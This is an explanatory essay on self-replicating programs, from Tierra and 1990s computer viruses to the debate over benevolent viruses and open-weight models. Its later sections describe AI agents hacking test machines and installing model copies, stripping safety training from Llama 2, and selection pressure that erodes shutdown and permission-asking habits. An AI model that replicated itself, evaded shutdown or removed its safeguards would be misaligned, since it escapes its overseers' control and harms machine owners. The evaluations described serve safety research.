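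In March 1999 a macro virus called Melissa arrived as a Word document attached to a message from someone the recipient knew. If the recipient opened it and allowed the macro to run, it used Microsoft's mail program, Outlook, to send the document to the first fifty entries in each of the user's address books. Companies shut down mail servers that could not handle the volume. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm, a short program in plain text that many people mistook for a love letter, sent itself to every entry in the address book and overwrote files, including photographs. Both needed someone to open an attachment, but a worm called Kak, which appeared in late 1999, used a flaw in Outlook Express to run as soon as the program displayed the message.

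In the first two cases, the software that carried the mail worked as intended. The messages were data in transit and became programs when the recipient's computer executed them. A Tierra server executed every organism it received, so an organism was closer to Melissa's attachment than to an ordinary letter. Tierra's language protected volunteers because it had no instruction for opening a file or reaching a machine outside the list, whereas a Word macro could read an address book and send mail to anyone in it. Ray's conclusion was mostly right, but the comparison gave the wrong reason for it, because even a message that runs as a program is safe to receive if the receiving software limits what it can do.

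That puts the burden on the receiving program, and Tierra's was faulty at first. In May 1996 Ray's team ran the new network version on four nodes with mutation switched off, and it ran for five days. When they switched mutation on later that month, it quickly crashed with segmentation violations, errors in which a program tries to use memory the operating system has not given it. The mutants were executing new instructions that nobody had tested properly, and some contained mistakes. The team needed about two weeks to correct them.

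A crash is much less serious than an escape, and nothing suggests that an organism came close to escaping. But attackers often start with this kind of error when they look for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine. In Shimomura's terms, the participants had agreed unanimously on what they thought the system did, a year before anyone found out how it really behaved under mutation.

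### What the network runs produced

Network traffic was the problem that affected other people. The first organism for the network checked whether its information about a node was recent by subtracting the time stamp from the current time and halving the result several times. If anything was left, the information was too old and the organism requested an update. When a mutation damaged the halving steps, almost everything looked old, and the organism sent request after request. Early in a run, the volume of requests grew by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. Ray responded as he had planned, by making each request use ten processor cycles instead of one.

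From late 1996, the team ran Tierra on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. Two users asked the team to remove it from their machines, probably because they had seen the processor constantly at full load. On 14 February 1997, someone complained that Tierra was causing packet storms, bursts of messages that clogged the network, and Ray restricted it to machines inside ATR. The team found that one cause was a programming error that cut a node off from incoming messages. When the organisms on that node died out, it executed random code in which about one instruction in 64 was a request for information. The team then removed that instruction from the language.

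A full-scale test in August showed that even Tierra's normal activity produced too much traffic. It overloaded sites with slow connections and accounted for as much as half of all traffic at some sites with fast ones. Ray decided to install a server at each site to measure and limit Tierra's total traffic, more than two years after he had promised hard limits.

Confinement had kept the organisms' code from running outside Tierra. But the organisms shared a network with everybody else, and they could do harm with legitimate messages, much as the Melissa virus did two years later. Participants at the workshop had discussed network floods only as possible attacks on Tierra.

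The scientific results were modest. Organisms in the network version ran several processors at once. Ray called each processor a cell and classified cells by the part of the code they executed. A later version of his starting organism had two cells for copying and eight for collecting information about other machines. He hoped that evolution would first preserve this division of labour and then add new cell types. Instead, for more than a year, the information-gathering cells disappeared in run after run, and organisms that sent their offspring to random machines took over.

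At the end of October 1997 Joseph Hart, a programmer on the project, found out why. Errors in the server software had prevented the organisms from detecting about 90 per cent of the network, so the cells that were supposed to choose a good destination used processor time and contributed almost nothing. After he fixed the errors, a run that began on 3 November kept both types of cell. Blakeslee reported in the *New York Times* article *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that the organisms were living on 150 computers worldwide, but that run used sixty machines, all at ATR. She quoted Ray as saying that the project had met its first goal, the survival of the organisms. It was too early to judge the second, a large increase in complexity.

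Accounts of the results differ. In *Evolution of Complexity*, an undated summary from around 2000, Ray wrote that the information-gathering cells had divided into two groups with different tasks, raising the number of cell types from two to three. Taylor and colleagues concluded that after five years the project had not increased the number at all. They and Ray may have counted differently. Ray admitted that differences between cells could be trivial, and that deciding which ones mattered took a lot of work that his team could only partly automate. Even on his count, the project added only one cell type, far short of a Cambrian explosion.

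The project seems to have ended for lack of results rather than because of an accident. Its runs reached about 150 machines, far short of the thousands proposed, and Ray acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much evolution in computers could achieve. The project's site, *Welcome to the Tierra home page*, lists a release of the network software as late as March 2004.

### Safety features that selection removes

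Hart's repair was in effect an unplanned test of the question that had divided Ray and Shimomura. The same cells disappeared when they were a burden and survived when they helped the organisms carrying them find good machines. Together with Askenazi's failure, this suggests that in a population of programs that copy themselves with errors, a feature that burdens its carrier will tend to disappear, even if it is useful to the person who added it. Many safety features are burdens of this kind. A program that shuts down on schedule, limits its own spreading or stops to check with a person will leave fewer copies than one that does none of these things.

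This can happen to AI systems wherever something like selection acts on them. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and the agent sometimes loses time by asking for permission. Training will then tend to weaken the habit of asking, even if the developer wants to keep it. Customers who choose the fastest agent can similarly lead companies to sell agents that ask less often. Autonomous replication, in which an AI system runs copies of itself without human help, would come closest to Askenazi's case. If every copy had an instruction to shut down after a week, only copies that had lost the instruction would be running in the second week. Computers normally copy files exactly, so the instruction would have to be lost in some other way, such as through further training or because each copy rewrites the instructions for the next.

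Developers could try to make the safe behaviour a selective advantage, as the information-gathering cells were once they worked. They could also put it where selection cannot change it. Ray's team did this with a function called Apocalypse, which killed every organism on a node at regular intervals. It was part of the server, not the organisms, so no mutation could remove it. But it cleared one node at a time, and immigrants from other nodes then refilled the empty soup. Askenazi had suggested the function for that reason, since it eliminated organisms that stayed on one node and favoured those that had already sent offspring to others. Shutting down an AI system on some machines while copies continue to run on others would similarly favour the copies that spread.

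## Whether self-replicating programs should be released

Ray asked volunteers to install Tierra, whereas virus writers spread their programs without permission. Computer viruses copy themselves by inserting their code into other programs, and by 1990 they were the only self-replicators that most computer users had encountered. Some researchers thought viruses were already close to being alive, and a few wanted to use them for practical tasks. Most security specialists thought that nobody should release one, even for a good purpose.

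*Beyond Artificial Intelligence, the Search for Artificial Life* (1990), a *New York Times* article about that February's conference in Santa Fe, quotes Russell Brand, a computer scientist who had worked on security for the government. Brand wanted researchers to think about the dangers in advance ("This is the only before we get") because people would struggle to control anything that escaped.

### Whether a computer virus is alive

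In their 1990 forecast, Farmer and Belin wrote that no single property separates living things from everything else. They listed eight properties they associated with life and treated being alive as a matter of degree. Computer viruses had most of the eight, so Farmer and Belin considered them partly alive and thought later ones might be as alive as biological viruses.

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, went through the same list and concluded that computer viruses were not alive. He also included growth, which Farmer and Belin had left out because crystals and garbage dumps grow too.

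| Property | Farmer and Belin on computer viruses | Spafford's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is a pattern rather than a particular object | Yes, a pattern in computer storage | Nearly, if computer memory counts as space |
| Reproduces | Yes | Doubtful, because the computer does the copying |
| Stores a description of itself | Yes | Yes, the clearest match |
| Has a metabolism | Uses its host's, as biological viruses do | No, the computer spends the energy |
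| Interacts with its environment | Yes | Yes, and most of the damage comes from this |
| Has parts that depend on each other | Yes, erasing one instruction can kill it | Yes, but it works again if somebody reassembles it |
| Withstands disturbance | Small electrical noise, but perhaps not changes to its code | Yes, some run on almost any configuration |
| Evolves | Only with programmers' help | No, programmers make the changes |
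| Grows | Not on their list | Yes, infections roughly doubled each year |

They disagreed most over reproduction and metabolism. Spafford argued that a virus is only a set of instructions, which the computer carries out. He compared it to the blueprints for a Xerox machine. Somebody could build the machine from the blueprints and then use it to copy them, but nobody would say the blueprints had reproduced themselves. He treated metabolism in the same way, noting that a computer of the time used as much energy running a game as running a virus.

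This argument also applies to biology. DNA relies on a cell's enzymes to copy it, and a biological virus relies on the cells it infects. Spafford could have replied that biological viruses are not alive either, as some biologists hold. But he also saw that calling a computer virus alive would imply that part of the computer around it was artificial life too.

Fred Cohen, who ran the first academic experiments with computer viruses in 1983, accepted a similar point. In an undated interview with the magazine Alive, *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he said that a virus is only half of a pair and is alive only in an environment. He and Spafford therefore agreed about how the copying works but disagreed about whether to call the result life.

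Spafford's point matters in practice whichever word people prefer, because if the computer does the copying, whoever controls the computer can stop it from copying. Ray had that control because he wrote the simulator, but the author of a virus gives up control by releasing it.

Spafford also feared that if people widely accepted computer viruses as artificial life, the idea might attract "the untrained, the careless, and the uncaring" to write more of them.

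### Spafford's case against open experiments

Spafford objected to experimenting with viruses on other people's machines. A virus runs without the owner's knowledge or consent, and its author cannot recall it once it has spread. Several hundred viruses were already so well established, he wrote, that they would keep spreading for years even if nobody wrote another. He did not object to studying viruses, and he thought that programs competing with one another could teach researchers about complex systems and defence.

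*Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995), a more sympathetic article in *Wired*, gives the example of a New York student whose computer caught the Jerusalem virus in late 1990. The virus had already been spreading for three years, and four years later it was still among the most commonly reported in the world.

Good intentions did not make a virus safe, because much of the damage came from bugs and unexpected interactions with other software. Rob Slade, who had written a guide to computer viruses, gave the example of the Ohio virus in the RISKS Digest (1995). It was not meant to destroy anything, but it corrupted disks when it interacted with a particular network operating system. The maker of ordinary software can usually send customers a correction for a bug, but a virus writer can't, because they don't know where the copies are.

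Spafford compared experiments with computer viruses to experiments with smallpox or anthrax. The comparison exaggerates the harm, since people mostly lost time, money and data to the computer viruses of that period. It is more accurate about who bears the risk. In both cases, an accident harms people who had no part in the experiment, and the harm can keep spreading after the experimenter stops.

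Scientists study smallpox in two high-security laboratories, and Spafford wanted comparable safeguards for research on computer viruses. He suggested building a computing environment so different from all existing ones that a virus could not work outside it, as in Core War, or studying only existing viruses in known environments. Farmer and Belin had written as though responsible researchers had already settled how to contain such programs, but Spafford called fail-safe methods "a major research topic in itself". He warned that self-reproducing code is "easier to write than to control", as the Morris worm had shown.

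He had also asked the *New York Times* in 1990 whether it would be ethical to release a real virus that protected people against leukemia without telling them. He thought an experimenter needed both informed consent and control over the spread. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence, the Search for Artificial Life* offered the Sabin polio vaccine as a counterexample. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus that vaccinated people can pass on, so it also immunises some people who never agreed to it.

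Health authorities have therefore sometimes accepted a self-spreading agent without everyone's consent. But they did so after large trials, against a disease that paralysed children, and they could watch for harm afterwards. That monitoring was necessary because the weakened virus occasionally regains its ability to paralyse, as it did in an outbreak in Haiti and the Dominican Republic in 2000. Nobody who wrote a helpful computer virus had tested it nearly as thoroughly or could offer a comparable benefit.

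### Cohen's case for useful viruses

People who wanted useful replicators had a precedent in the worms that John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center described in 1982. These looked for idle workstations on the laboratory's network and copied parts of themselves onto them. According to Spafford, the worms reclaimed file space, shut off idle workstations and delivered mail.

In his 1994 conference paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, Vesselin Bontchev, who studied computer viruses at the University of Hamburg, also described how the experiments ended. He wrote that the worms could not check whether they had copied themselves correctly, and that corrupted copies left running overnight crashed machines across the network. Shoch and Hupp had built in a signal to stop every copy, and it worked, but they were running the worms on their own laboratory's network,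 where they could find the machines and restart them.

Cohen thought such programs could do much more. He had shown that viruses could in principle carry out any computation a computer can. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes his proposal to reverse the usual relation between hardware and software. Programs would move around a network, using computers as needed, and would outlast the individual machines they ran on.

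His best-known example was the maintenance virus, which he described in 1991. The Viterbi engineering school at USC, where he had done his early experiments, lists the virus's tasks as deleting old files, clearing disk space and checking for errors, which system administrators would otherwise do by hand. In one experiment that Dibbell reported, the programs randomly varied how they searched for unwanted files, and the least wasteful versions survived.

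Cohen had also considered how administrators could consent to a maintenance virus and later remove it. As Bontchev described the design, the virus entered a machine only if it found a file that the administrator had put there as an invitation. Copies that did too little work were killed automatically, which limited their number, and administrators could shut down the whole population by deleting the invitation files. On a network with careful administrators, these controls answered much of Spafford's case.

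Bontchev pointed out that the virus checked only the name of the invitation file, and that an attacker could easily edit the virus to remove the check or add something harmful. A more basic objection was that each computer could delete its own temporary files on a schedule, so copying a program around the network to do the same job added traffic and risk for no gain.

Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus. By September 1991 readers of the RISKS Digest were discussing a "Prize for Most Useful Computer Virus", presumably the same contest, and Spafford published a reply to it early the next year. *Are There Good Viruses?* (2009), a short blog article, says that Cohen had not paid. The unpaid prize is only weak evidence against him, because programmers may have decided that the money wasn't worth the risk to their reputations. In the *Alive* interview, Cohen said that other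 researchers had tried to keep him from getting grants and that a conference had censored his paper on benevolent viruses. If his account is accurate, good examples are scarce partly because few people were free to work on them.

The two sides also defined "virus" differently. Cohen counted any program that reproduces, which would include a compiler translating its own source code. Spafford accepted that people use "viruses" in this sense every day, but pointed out that these users know what the programs do and generally control the copying. Cohen considered it unethical to claim that no benevolent viruses existed, since he and others had published examples.

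Bontchev tried to design a replicator that would satisfy both sides. It would install itself on a computer only if the owner had requested that particular program in a digitally signed message, and only after proving its identity. Its makers could use the same system to send corrections or an order to stop. He thought some companies already had something close to this in antivirus software that offered to copy its latest version onto each computer logging in to the office network. Users who refused couldn't use the network.

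Bontchev admitted that few people would call his design a virus. It is persuasive because it removes the uninvited spreading that people feared. Slade wrote that what remained was mainly an advanced system for distributing software, and Bontchev had not shown that it needed to replicate.

### Dibbell's argument that replicators were coming anyway

Dibbell wanted readers to stop seeing viruses only as vandalism. One of his most sympathetic subjects, the New York student who called himself Hellraiser, had once painted graffiti and thought of viruses as an electronic form of it. He later founded a magazine that taught others to write them. But he eventually came round to Spafford's view of consent, decided that it was wrong to "pollute" other people's systems, and gave up viruses.

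Mark Ludwig, a physicist in Arizona, thought ordinary computer viruses were a fairer test of how living things might arise than the organisms in Ray's Tierra. Ray had designed Tierra to suit his organisms, so a critic could say he had built in their lifelike behaviour, but nobody had designed the personal computer's operating system with viruses in mind. This is a good scientific reason to study viruses on real computers, but not to release them, because a researcher can run the same operating system on isolated machines.

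Dibbell himself argued that the spread of replicators was inevitable. He wrote that the internet was becoming a single enormous computer, and that free-ranging programs might be the best way to use it. People would keep writing viruses anyway, so this was "a niche that will be filled". Langton told him, "We're just going to have to live with them." Dibbell thought it better to cultivate useful digital organisms deliberately, and hoped some might provide antidotes to the harmful ones.

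The prediction was right, as people have kept writing viruses and worms, but the recommendation doesn't follow from it. One species can keep another out of a niche if both need the same resources, but Ray's organisms could run only inside Tierra servers and wouldn't have competed with the viruses on people's disks. Dibbell's other main example, General Magic's Telescript system, sent software agents to remote computers to buy, sell and exchange information for their users. Those agents also ran only where somebody had installed an interpreter, and they had strict limits on replication. Both projects supported a case for mobile programs that run with permission, which Spafford had little reason to oppose.

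### Slade's three questions

Slade posted "Viral Morality: A Call for Discussion" to the RISKS digest in March 1995, a month after Dibbell's article appeared. He proposed three questions about any inherently dangerous new technology. Does it have a useful application? Can it do that job better than existing technology? Can people control the danger?

He thought viruses failed on the second and third questions. People had proposed many uses for them, but other software already did each job at least as well. Defenders often cited one virus that compressed files and another that encrypted them. Both contained code stolen from ordinary programs that did the same work, and Slade found them buggier and harder to use than the originals.

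A virus's built-in controls could fail, and anyone could remove them. Some people had suggested releasing other viruses to hunt down those that went wrong. Slade pointed out that the Ohio virus was itself a virus hunter.

Cohen often mentioned viruses that had run since 1986 without ill effects. Slade answered that Cohen had not described them in enough detail for anyone else to check. He also noted that Cohen spoke of a "viral computing environment", which implied a place separate from ordinary computers. This second point partly helps Cohen, because a separate environment whose users had all agreed to take part could pass the third question.

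Slade considered the objection that a crude technology cannot improve if nobody works on it. He accepted the principle but said that the people who exchanged viruses weren't doing that work. He had never seen their magazines discuss legitimate uses or methods of control. He also denied that publishing a virus's code was harmless, because code that anyone could download eventually infected ordinary machines.

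Later developments mostly support him. Software companies now fix millions of computers automatically, but they do it with signed updates sent from their own servers, not with programs that spread by themselves. From 1999, volunteers installed a program from the SETI@home project that used their idle home computers to search for signals from other civilisations. The project achieved much of what Cohen wanted from wandering programs, and it did so without replication.

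In August 2003 somebody released a worm that appeared to be helpful. Welchia entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster, and tried to download Microsoft's patch for the flaw. Its search for more machines flooded networks with traffic and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Welchia was useful on some computers but harmful overall, and the owners had not asked for it.

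Cohen still held his view many years later, when he said in BBVA OpenMind's *the history of computer viruses* that reproducing programs had enormous potential, "largely unrealized as of today".

### The same questions about open AI models

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Some developers publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Weights do not copy themselves, and people install them on purpose, so Spafford's complaint about hidden intrusion does not apply to the users. But if a criminal uses the model to defraud someone, the victim has not consented to anything, and the developer cannot get the copies back.

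The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models. Open weights help research and business, especially for people with few resources. But nobody can recall them after release, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and misuse is harder to prevent or trace because it can happen where no company is watching.

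Open weights easily satisfy Slade's first question. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier, and researchers can study the model's internal workings.

Whether people need a released model depends on the job. Most people who want help with writing or programming can use a model that a company runs on its own servers, where the company can correct it, watch for abuse or withdraw it. Such a service is a poor substitute for researchers who need to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, or for users who fear that a company or government will cut them off. Both groups want a released model partly because its release is permanent, which is also what makes the release dangerous.

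Control is the hardest of the three. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, using one graphics processor. Slade had made the same complaint about viruses, that anyone with the code could remove the checks.

Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by filtering the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that leaving out certain dangerous biology made it much harder to teach to models later. The models could still use such information when somebody supplied it in a prompt, so the method only reduces the danger.

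Supporters of release answer that a model's danger should be judged against what criminals can already do using search engines and other models. This standard is reasonable, and it makes the answer depend on the model. Publishing one that is no more capable than those already available adds little danger, but the first open model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon would add a great deal. A developer who discovered this after publishing the model could not undo the release. Developers therefore need to test a model before they publish it, with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

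A developer who is unsure can also wait and publish the weights later. In the meantime, researchers and small companies go without the model, and a competitor may publish something similar. These drawbacks are a good reason not to hold back ordinary models indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to hurry with a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

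## What a program needs to evolve outside the laboratory

The viruses that Spafford and Slade wanted to keep off other people's computers changed only when a programmer rewrote them. Many researchers in the 1990s thought programs were unlikely to start evolving by themselves on real computers, because ordinary code is brittle.

Ray expressed brittleness as the ratio of working programs to possible programs, which he wrote is "virtually zero" in the machine languages of real computers. If nearly every altered copy fails to run, mutation produces almost no working variants for selection to act on. Ray therefore thought that worms, viruses and Core War programs were unlikely ever to evolve, and he called that fortunate.

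### How many variants a program has

Ray blamed brittleness partly on the number of different instructions in a language. Living cells build their proteins from 20 amino acids, which DNA encodes with 64 three-letter codes, and he gave Tierra's language, Tierran, a similarly small set of 32 instructions. Redcode, the language of Core War, has only about ten operations, but most of them include one or two numbers that specify where in memory to act, and a mutation can change those numbers too. Counting every combination as a separate instruction, Ray estimated that Redcode has about 10¹¹. A typical processor with 32-bit instructions has 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

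Tierran instructions contain no numbers. An organism that needs a number builds it in its processor, using one instruction that flips the lowest binary digit and another that shifts all the digits left, which doubles the value. To make 5 from 0, it flips the lowest digit to get 1, shifts to get 2, shifts again to get 4, and flips the lowest digit to get 5.

The difference is large for a program of 80 instructions, the length of Tierra's ancestor. In Tierran, each of the 80 can change into any of 31 others, which gives 80 × 31 = 2,480 variants with one instruction replaced. The table shows the same calculation for the other two languages. Its last column shows how long a population would take to make that many copying errors. The times are based on Tierra's rate of one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and on the ancestor's ratio of about ten instructions executed for each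 one copied.

| Language | Different instructions | Variants with one instruction replaced | Instructions executed to make that many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierran | 32 | 2,480 | 25 to 62 million |
| 32-bit processor | about 4.3 billion | about 344 billion | 3.4 to 8.6 quadrillion |
| Redcode | about 100 billion | about 8 trillion | 80 to 200 quadrillion |

Ray's longest run lasted 15 billion instructions, which was enough to try the neighbours of a Tierran program hundreds of times. On the 32-bit processor, trying a program's neighbours just once would take a run more than 200,000 times as long.

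This comparison exaggerates Tierra's advantage. Tierra's mutations flipped single bits, and each Tierran instruction has five bits, so a single flip could produce only 400 of the 2,480 variants. The same program on a 32-bit processor has 2,560 one-bit variants, only about six times as many. The number of variants therefore can't be the whole explanation, and how many of them work must also matter.

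Working programs may be extremely rare in Tierra as well. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible programs of 80 Tierran instructions, and Ray did not know how many of them could replicate. In several days his system collected more than 29,000 self-replicating programs of over 300 different lengths, a tiny fraction of what is possible. Evolution can still find working programs if they lie close enough together that a single change often turns one into another.

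### Addressing by template

Ray's other precaution against brittleness concerned how a program finds its own parts. On an ordinary processor, an instruction to jump elsewhere in the code gives the destination as a number. If a mutation inserts an instruction, everything after it shifts by one place, and jumps across that point land in the wrong spot.

Ray copied a different method from biology, where one protein finds another by its matching shape, without a record of its location. He called the method address by template. A Tierran jump is followed by a short pattern made from two kinds of instruction that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. If the pattern is 0001, Tierra searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues the program from there. When a block of code moves, the pattern marking it moves too, so jumps to it still work. If Tierra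 finds no match within a set distance, it records an error, ignores the jump and continues the program.

Tierra's parasites show how much a mutant could lose and still reproduce. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with 1100 and its own end with 1110. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 turned the first marker into the second, so an organism with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80, and its daughters lacked the copying routine. On an ordinary machine, the daughters would have failed when they called the missing routine. In Tierra, the search for 1100 continued into the neighbours' code, and a daughter within a few hundred instructions of a complete organism could use that organism's routine to copy itself.

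The timing also fits. At Tierra's error rate, a particular one of the 400 possible flips should occur about once every 4 to 10 million executed instructions, and Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million. Other mutations could also produce parasites, which would make them appear sooner.

Ray admitted that he could not say which features of Tierra were essential, because his first design had worked and he had no failures to compare it with. An experiment in Core War suggests that a small instruction set and templates are not always necessary. In *Core Wars Genetics*, adapted from a January 1991 paper, Perry described breeding Redcode programs from random code at the University of California, Los Angeles. The programs fought human-written opponents, and the winners supplied the code for the next generation. They won 0.2 per cent of their battles at the start and 21 per cent in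 the tenth generation. Perry entered two of the evolved programs in the 1990 international tournament, where they finished 12th and 16th of 26.

Perry had made it easier for his programs to evolve. He exchanged only whole instructions between parents, because cutting Redcode instructions in the middle would have produced too many invalid ones. More importantly, a separate program scored and bred his programs, so a mutation could not damage their means of reproduction. A virus loose on the internet would have to copy itself, and any mutation that broke its copying code would leave it unable to reproduce.

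### Spafford against Farmer and Belin

Spafford accepted that somebody might program a very complex virus to evolve. He expected such a virus to be "many orders of magnitude larger than most host programs" and probably larger than the operating system, so he doubted that it could run on enough computers to evolve. A typical virus of the time was 200 to 4,000 bytes long. Some disguised themselves by encrypting or rearranging their code in each new copy, but every copy still did the same things. The closest thing to evolution he reported was two strains of one Macintosh virus that combined into infections unlike either parent, most of which could not spread further.

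Farmer and Belin agreed that random changes almost always destroyed the viruses of 1990. They still expected an evolving virus to appear eventually, because they thought viruses would become more complex as computers became more common and better connected. They did not explain how its makers would overcome this brittleness, which they thought was probably the central problem in the study of artificial life.

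Spafford gave no calculation for his estimate of size, and Tierra seems to contradict it. Tierra's ancestor contained only 400 bits (50 bytes) of information, and some of its descendants shrank to 22 instructions. These organisms could be small because the simulator provided a language that tolerated mutations and protected their memory. A virus carrying such a simulator would have been very large by 1994 standards. On real computers, Spafford has so far been right about random mutation, since programmers rather than copying errors have supplied the new abilities of viruses and worms. Farmer and Belin gave no date for the evolving virus they predicted, so its absence doesn't refute them.

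### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray, Spafford, and Farmer and Belin all assumed that a person would write the first replicator. Later experiments showed that this is not always necessary. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) traces these experiments back to John Koza, who found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search and then evolved them further.

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. It began with a simulated soup of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the copying instructions copied one byte at a time. In each round the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and separated the halves again. Programs could overwrite themselves and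 their partners. The experiment used no fitness function.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The team detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since copies compress much better than random bytes. To check whether the replicators had been there from the start by luck, the team ran 1,000 soups for only 128 rounds, and replicators took over just three. Switching off background mutation made little difference. The team concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

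Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) revised that conclusion in *BFF*. The two groups overlap, and the later one had built a test that recognises a replicator directly, before it takes over. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, while drawing random strings of bytes took about 29 million. But when the researchers drew half the bytes from the instructions and one other helpful value, random drawing needed only about 94,000. Interaction between programs was therefore not especially good at finding replicators, though replicators still needed it to spread through the soup.

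A chance of one in 29 million is small, but far from "virtually zero". It also depends heavily on the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw replicators arise in emulations of two 1970s processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. Those on the 8080 were only two bytes long, repeated over and over. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long, and it spread readily once they put it in. Replicators probably arise by chance only where very short ones are possible.

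These results weaken the claim that real machine code is too brittle to evolve at all, but they don't make a spontaneous virus likely. The Z80 emulator redirected every memory access to somewhere inside the 32 bytes of the paired programs, so a faulty program could not stray outside and crash. Each replicator also already had its next host beside it. On an ordinary computer, a program would need far more than a few bytes of code to find other files or machines and get permission to change them, and that much code is very unlikely to arise by chance all at once.

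### Language models as a source of variation

Software is brittle when it is changed at random. Programmers alter working software every day, and it usually still works because they know what each part is for. Language models can now make such deliberate changes, so a program that contained or could call on one would not have to depend on random changes that happen to work.

Researchers in artificial life were early to replace random mutation with a language model. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, Evolution through Large Models. Its language model had learned from records of programmers' changes to their code and their explanations of those changes. It rewrote programs that specified the bodies of simulated robots, and it explored possible designs much faster than random mutation had. Selection still determined which designs survived,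 but there were many more working designs to select from.

Language models also weaken a limit that Spafford noticed. He wrote that viruses fell into species, each adapted to one type of machine and unable to survive on another. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that a model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan et al., 2026) warns of malware defined by "the capacity to reason about targets" and adapt to what it observes, whereas a conventional worm can use only the methods its author gave it.

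Spafford's prediction about size was right for this kind of program. Even with each parameter compressed to half a byte, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, a million times the size of the largest typical viruses he described. But storage and network capacity have grown too, and many ordinary computers can now hold and run such a model. Its size makes copying slower and easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

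### Tests of autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is now a standard subject of AI evaluations. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, broke the task into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there while avoiding human control. Its 20 families of tasks all run in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

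The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models were good at using the websites of computing providers, but they failed identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. Some scores may have been too low, because models sometimes noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. But AISI also noted that a model could pass every part separately and still fail to combine them.

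In May 2026 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that agents had both broken into computers on a test network and installed working copies of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Both were copying the weights of Qwen, a model that anyone can download, rather than their own. A smaller Qwen model acting by itself also reached 33 per cent. The copies could repeat the process on another machine. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) notes that the researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers, so the percentages do not show how often an agent would succeed against well-maintained ones.

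Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study considers cheap household devices, which nobody could switch off centrally. They found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that GLM-5.2 spread an 8-billion-parameter model to all eight machines on an isolated network in four out of five runs, and to seven in the other.

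These tests also had generous conditions. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. GLM-5.2 was also spreading a model much smaller than itself. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, so the copied model could not yet have reliably continued the spread. They expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

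Such a replicator would run slowly. When the researchers themselves installed a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen television boxes costing $55 each, it produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population on such devices would double within days. If it doubled every three days and nobody intervened, one copy would become a million in about two months.

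Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a September 2025 paper which argued that being able to copy itself is not enough to make an AI system dangerous, and that its persistence, objectives and access to tools matter more. That is a fair objection to treating any of these percentages as a measure of risk. The argument is less reassuring about agents that can already break into machines, since they also have some of those other properties.

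### When copying becomes evolution

All of these evaluations measured copying. A million identical copies of a model could do a great deal of harm, as the Morris worm did with far fewer copies, but they would not be evolving. Langton's loops also copied themselves without evolving, and people who want replicators that can't evolve may choose this kind of design.

Model weights tolerate small changes better than machine code does. Developers routinely round every number in a model to save space, and the model still works nearly as well. So if a replicating model retrained itself slightly before each copy, its descendants would differ and most would function. But training a model takes much more memory and computation than running it, so this is implausible on a television box.

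Passing on a change through written notes takes fewer resources. According to Wallstreetcn, when each generation in the Anthropic study handed its notes on solving technical problems to the next, the success rate for installing the model rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. Later copies did better because of what earlier ones had worked out, so the improvement was heritable even though the weights had not changed. Evolution by natural selection would follow if different lines of copies carried different notes and the lines with better notes spread further.

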